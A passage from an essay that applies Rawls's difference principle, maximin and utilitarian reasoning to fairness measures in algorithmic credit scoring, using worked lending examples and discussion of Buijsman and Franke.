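| Would-be defaulters approved | 43% and 26% | 25% and 26% | 43% and 74% | Rule 2 |

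Neither of the last two measures is a sensible guide on its own, because a lender could eliminate wrongful refusals by approving everyone and bad loans by approving no one. To combine them, the designer has to decide how much each kind of mistake harms a borrower.

Once she has decided this, the best rule for the worse-off group may be the utilitarian one. If a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, B's average well-being is 0.22 under Rule 1 and 0.03 under Rule 3. If a default does only a fifth as much harm as a repaid loan does good, both groups do best when the lender approves everyone. The two groups do not compete as long as the lender can approve everyone who would benefit on average.

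They do compete when money is short. Suppose the lender can make only 440 loans and a default again does as much harm as a repaid loan does good. A utilitarian would approve everyone in the high band, 400 people in A and 40 in B. That gives A an average of 0.40 and B an average of 0.16. Someone who gave B absolute priority would move 60 of A's loans to B's middle band, which would raise B's average to 0.22 and lower A's to 0.34. The lender would then approve 50% of B and only 42.5% of A, so this priority goes further than demographic parity. A would also lose 48 units of well-being while B gained 12, which is the kind of exchange Harsanyi objected to.

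### Is a lender part of the basic structure?

Rawls intended his principles for the basic structure of society. The Prindle Institute (2026) stresses this when it asks whether algorithms can be fair at all, and lists the structure's parts as the constitution, the judiciary, property, the economy and the family. One bank's scoring rule does not seem to belong on that list.

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) replies that companies are part of society and that their decisions affect how it is organised. He argues that a society could not live up to Rawls's principles if only its government cared about the worst off. This gives companies a reason to care about the worst off, but it does not show that each company must maximise their welfare in every decision.

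A better reply is that laws about lending can belong to the basic structure even if a particular lender's rule does not. *A Response* (2024) says that the difference principle covers much of contract and property law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls meant legislators with full knowledge of the relevant facts about their society to apply the principle when they organise the economy. So a regulator writing rules for all lenders could reasonably consult the principle. But she would have to compare a fairness constraint with other laws, such as a tax on lenders that paid for grants to poor people. The best arrangement for the least advantaged might leave lenders free to be as accurate as they can.

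The regulator would also have to identify the least advantaged, who may not be the group a model serves worst. A well-paid lawyer in B with an irregular income may get a low score, while a cleaner in A with steady wages gets a high one. Under Rawls's definition, the cleaner has the better claim to priority. For this reason, Buijsman recommends monitoring the effects on people of low socio-economic status, and the regulator could compare income groups as well as A and B.

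### Fair systems in an unfair whole

Another difficulty, which Franke (2024) points out in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, is that a society may not satisfy the difference principle even if every system in it does.

In an invented case, a bank's system can give Ann 2 units and Ben 10, or give them 3 each. An employer's system can give Ann 10 and Ben 2, or again 3 each. If each institution applies maximin separately, both choose the equal option, and Ann and Ben end up with a total of 6 units each. They would both have been better off under the unequal options, which would have given them 12 each.

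*Towards Just AI Systems*, an online essay that builds on Franke's article, answers the possible defence that such cases are rare by arguing that even independent random gains and losses tend to average out over many decisions. Suppose each of ten systems can give each person either 2 units for certain or an equal chance of 1 or 5. Maximin favours the certain 2 units every time, for a total of 20. Anyone who took all ten gambles would get 30 on average, with only about a 5% chance of getting less than 20.

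In a society of 1,000 people, though, that 5% is about 55 people who would end up below 20, and a strict follower of maximin would care about them first. The gambles also may not be independent. The essay points out that a bad credit score can affect hiring and insurance, so the same people may lose each time. When losses accumulate, protecting the worst off in each system makes more sense, but someone still has to look at the systems together.

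A published response to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality. Such policies reach people whatever combination of systems has harmed them. They would do little about harms that money can't easily repair, such as time in jail, so a court would still have reason to examine its own risk tool.

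### Averages within groups

A group's average is a poor guide to how its worst-off members fare. Under Rule 1, B's average of 0.22 comes from 72 people who gain a unit, 100 who get nothing and 28 who lose one. A constraint could raise the average and still push more people into default.

Using smaller groups helps only up to a point. If each group contains only one applicant, every rule that makes any mistakes has a maximum group error of 100%, so minimax ranks all such rules equally. To compare them, we have to average errors over more than one person.

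*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) explains that Rawls wanted to give priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more people than the very worst off. The paper finds that several plausible definitions of this group lead to something close to strict priority for the worst-off individual if we also want to avoid cyclical rankings. But substantial aggregation is possible if the group includes everyone below a cutoff that depends on the lowest level of benefit, such as twice what the worst-off person has.

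### Buijsman's way of choosing a measure

Buijsman uses both parts of Rawls's second principle to choose between fairness measures. If a decision concerns access to positions in society, as in hiring and education, fair equality of opportunity applies. He thinks some form of demographic parity fits this best, since talent is spread equally across groups. A designer may accept lower accuracy to achieve parity, but should check that this doesn't leave the disadvantaged group worse off. The fairness measure called "equal opportunity", which requires equal true positive rates, is not what Rawls meant by the term.

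For other decisions, Buijsman applies the difference principle. The designer focuses on the type of error that most affects people's welfare, and gives up accuracy only when doing so makes the worst off better off in absolute terms. In cancer diagnosis, he expects missed cases to do more harm than false alarms if doctors confirm a diagnosis before treatment. That supports equal false negative rates, even if somewhat fewer diagnoses are correct overall.

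Buijsman thinks defaults matter most in lending. He discusses Zou and Khern-am-nuai's 2022 study of mortgage applications, in which a fairness method reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4% to 1.46%. Approvals of Black applicants rose by 165%, but their average loan fell by 36% and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. Buijsman would accept the loss of accuracy if Black applicants were better off overall. He suspects they were not, because so many of the new borrowers might default.

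This is a sensible test, but it does not follow from the harm of defaults that false positive rates should be equal, as Buijsman infers. Under Rule 1, the lender approves a larger share of would-be defaulters in A than in B. It could equalise these rates by making more bad loans in B, which would harm the group Buijsman wants to protect, or by refusing more people in A, which would do nothing for B. The first change would fail his test of absolute welfare, and the test gives no reason to make the second. A designer who follows Buijsman should therefore estimate the worst-off group's welfare directly wherever she can, and use an error rate only as a rough guide.

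### When different people are worst off

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main argument for the difference principle is reciprocity. Rawls compared his principle with a rival that guarantees basic liberties and a decent minimum income and then maximises average utility. The rival allows richer people to gain at the expense of poorer ones as long as the poorer ones stay above the minimum, which the difference principle rules out. A government that followed the difference principle could therefore tell the least advantaged that no other economic system would have made them better off.

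This answer works if the same people have least under every system. If different rules would put different people at the bottom, "the least advantaged" refers to a position, not to particular people. Suppose one rule gives Ann 3 units and Ben 4, and another gives Ann 20 and Ben 2. The difference principle favours the first rule because the worst-off person gets 3 units under it and only 2 under the second. But that person is Ann, who would have been far better off under the second rule. The only reason the government can give her is that Ben would then have had slightly less than she has now.

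Rawls could reply that Ann would have agreed to the principle before she knew who she was. He thought such hypothetical agreement could justify a principle, so Ann can't object merely that she never agreed to anything. But someone reasoning as Harsanyi recommends would have chosen the other rule, and could offer Ben the same kind of justification. If we instead compare Ann's and Ben's complaints, as Scanlon does, Ann stands to lose 17 units and Ben only 2, from nearly the same low level. Ann seems to have the stronger complaint unless falling from 4 to 2 would be a disaster for Ben.

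Giving priority to a group does not fully avoid the problem. The group's members stay the same whatever the lender does, and B has the lower average well-being under all three lending rules, but which members of B do badly still depends on the rule. If defaults do little harm, Rule 3 raises B's average, but some members default who would not have defaulted under Rule 1. The lender can tell them that Rule 3 was better for B, but the benefit went to other people.
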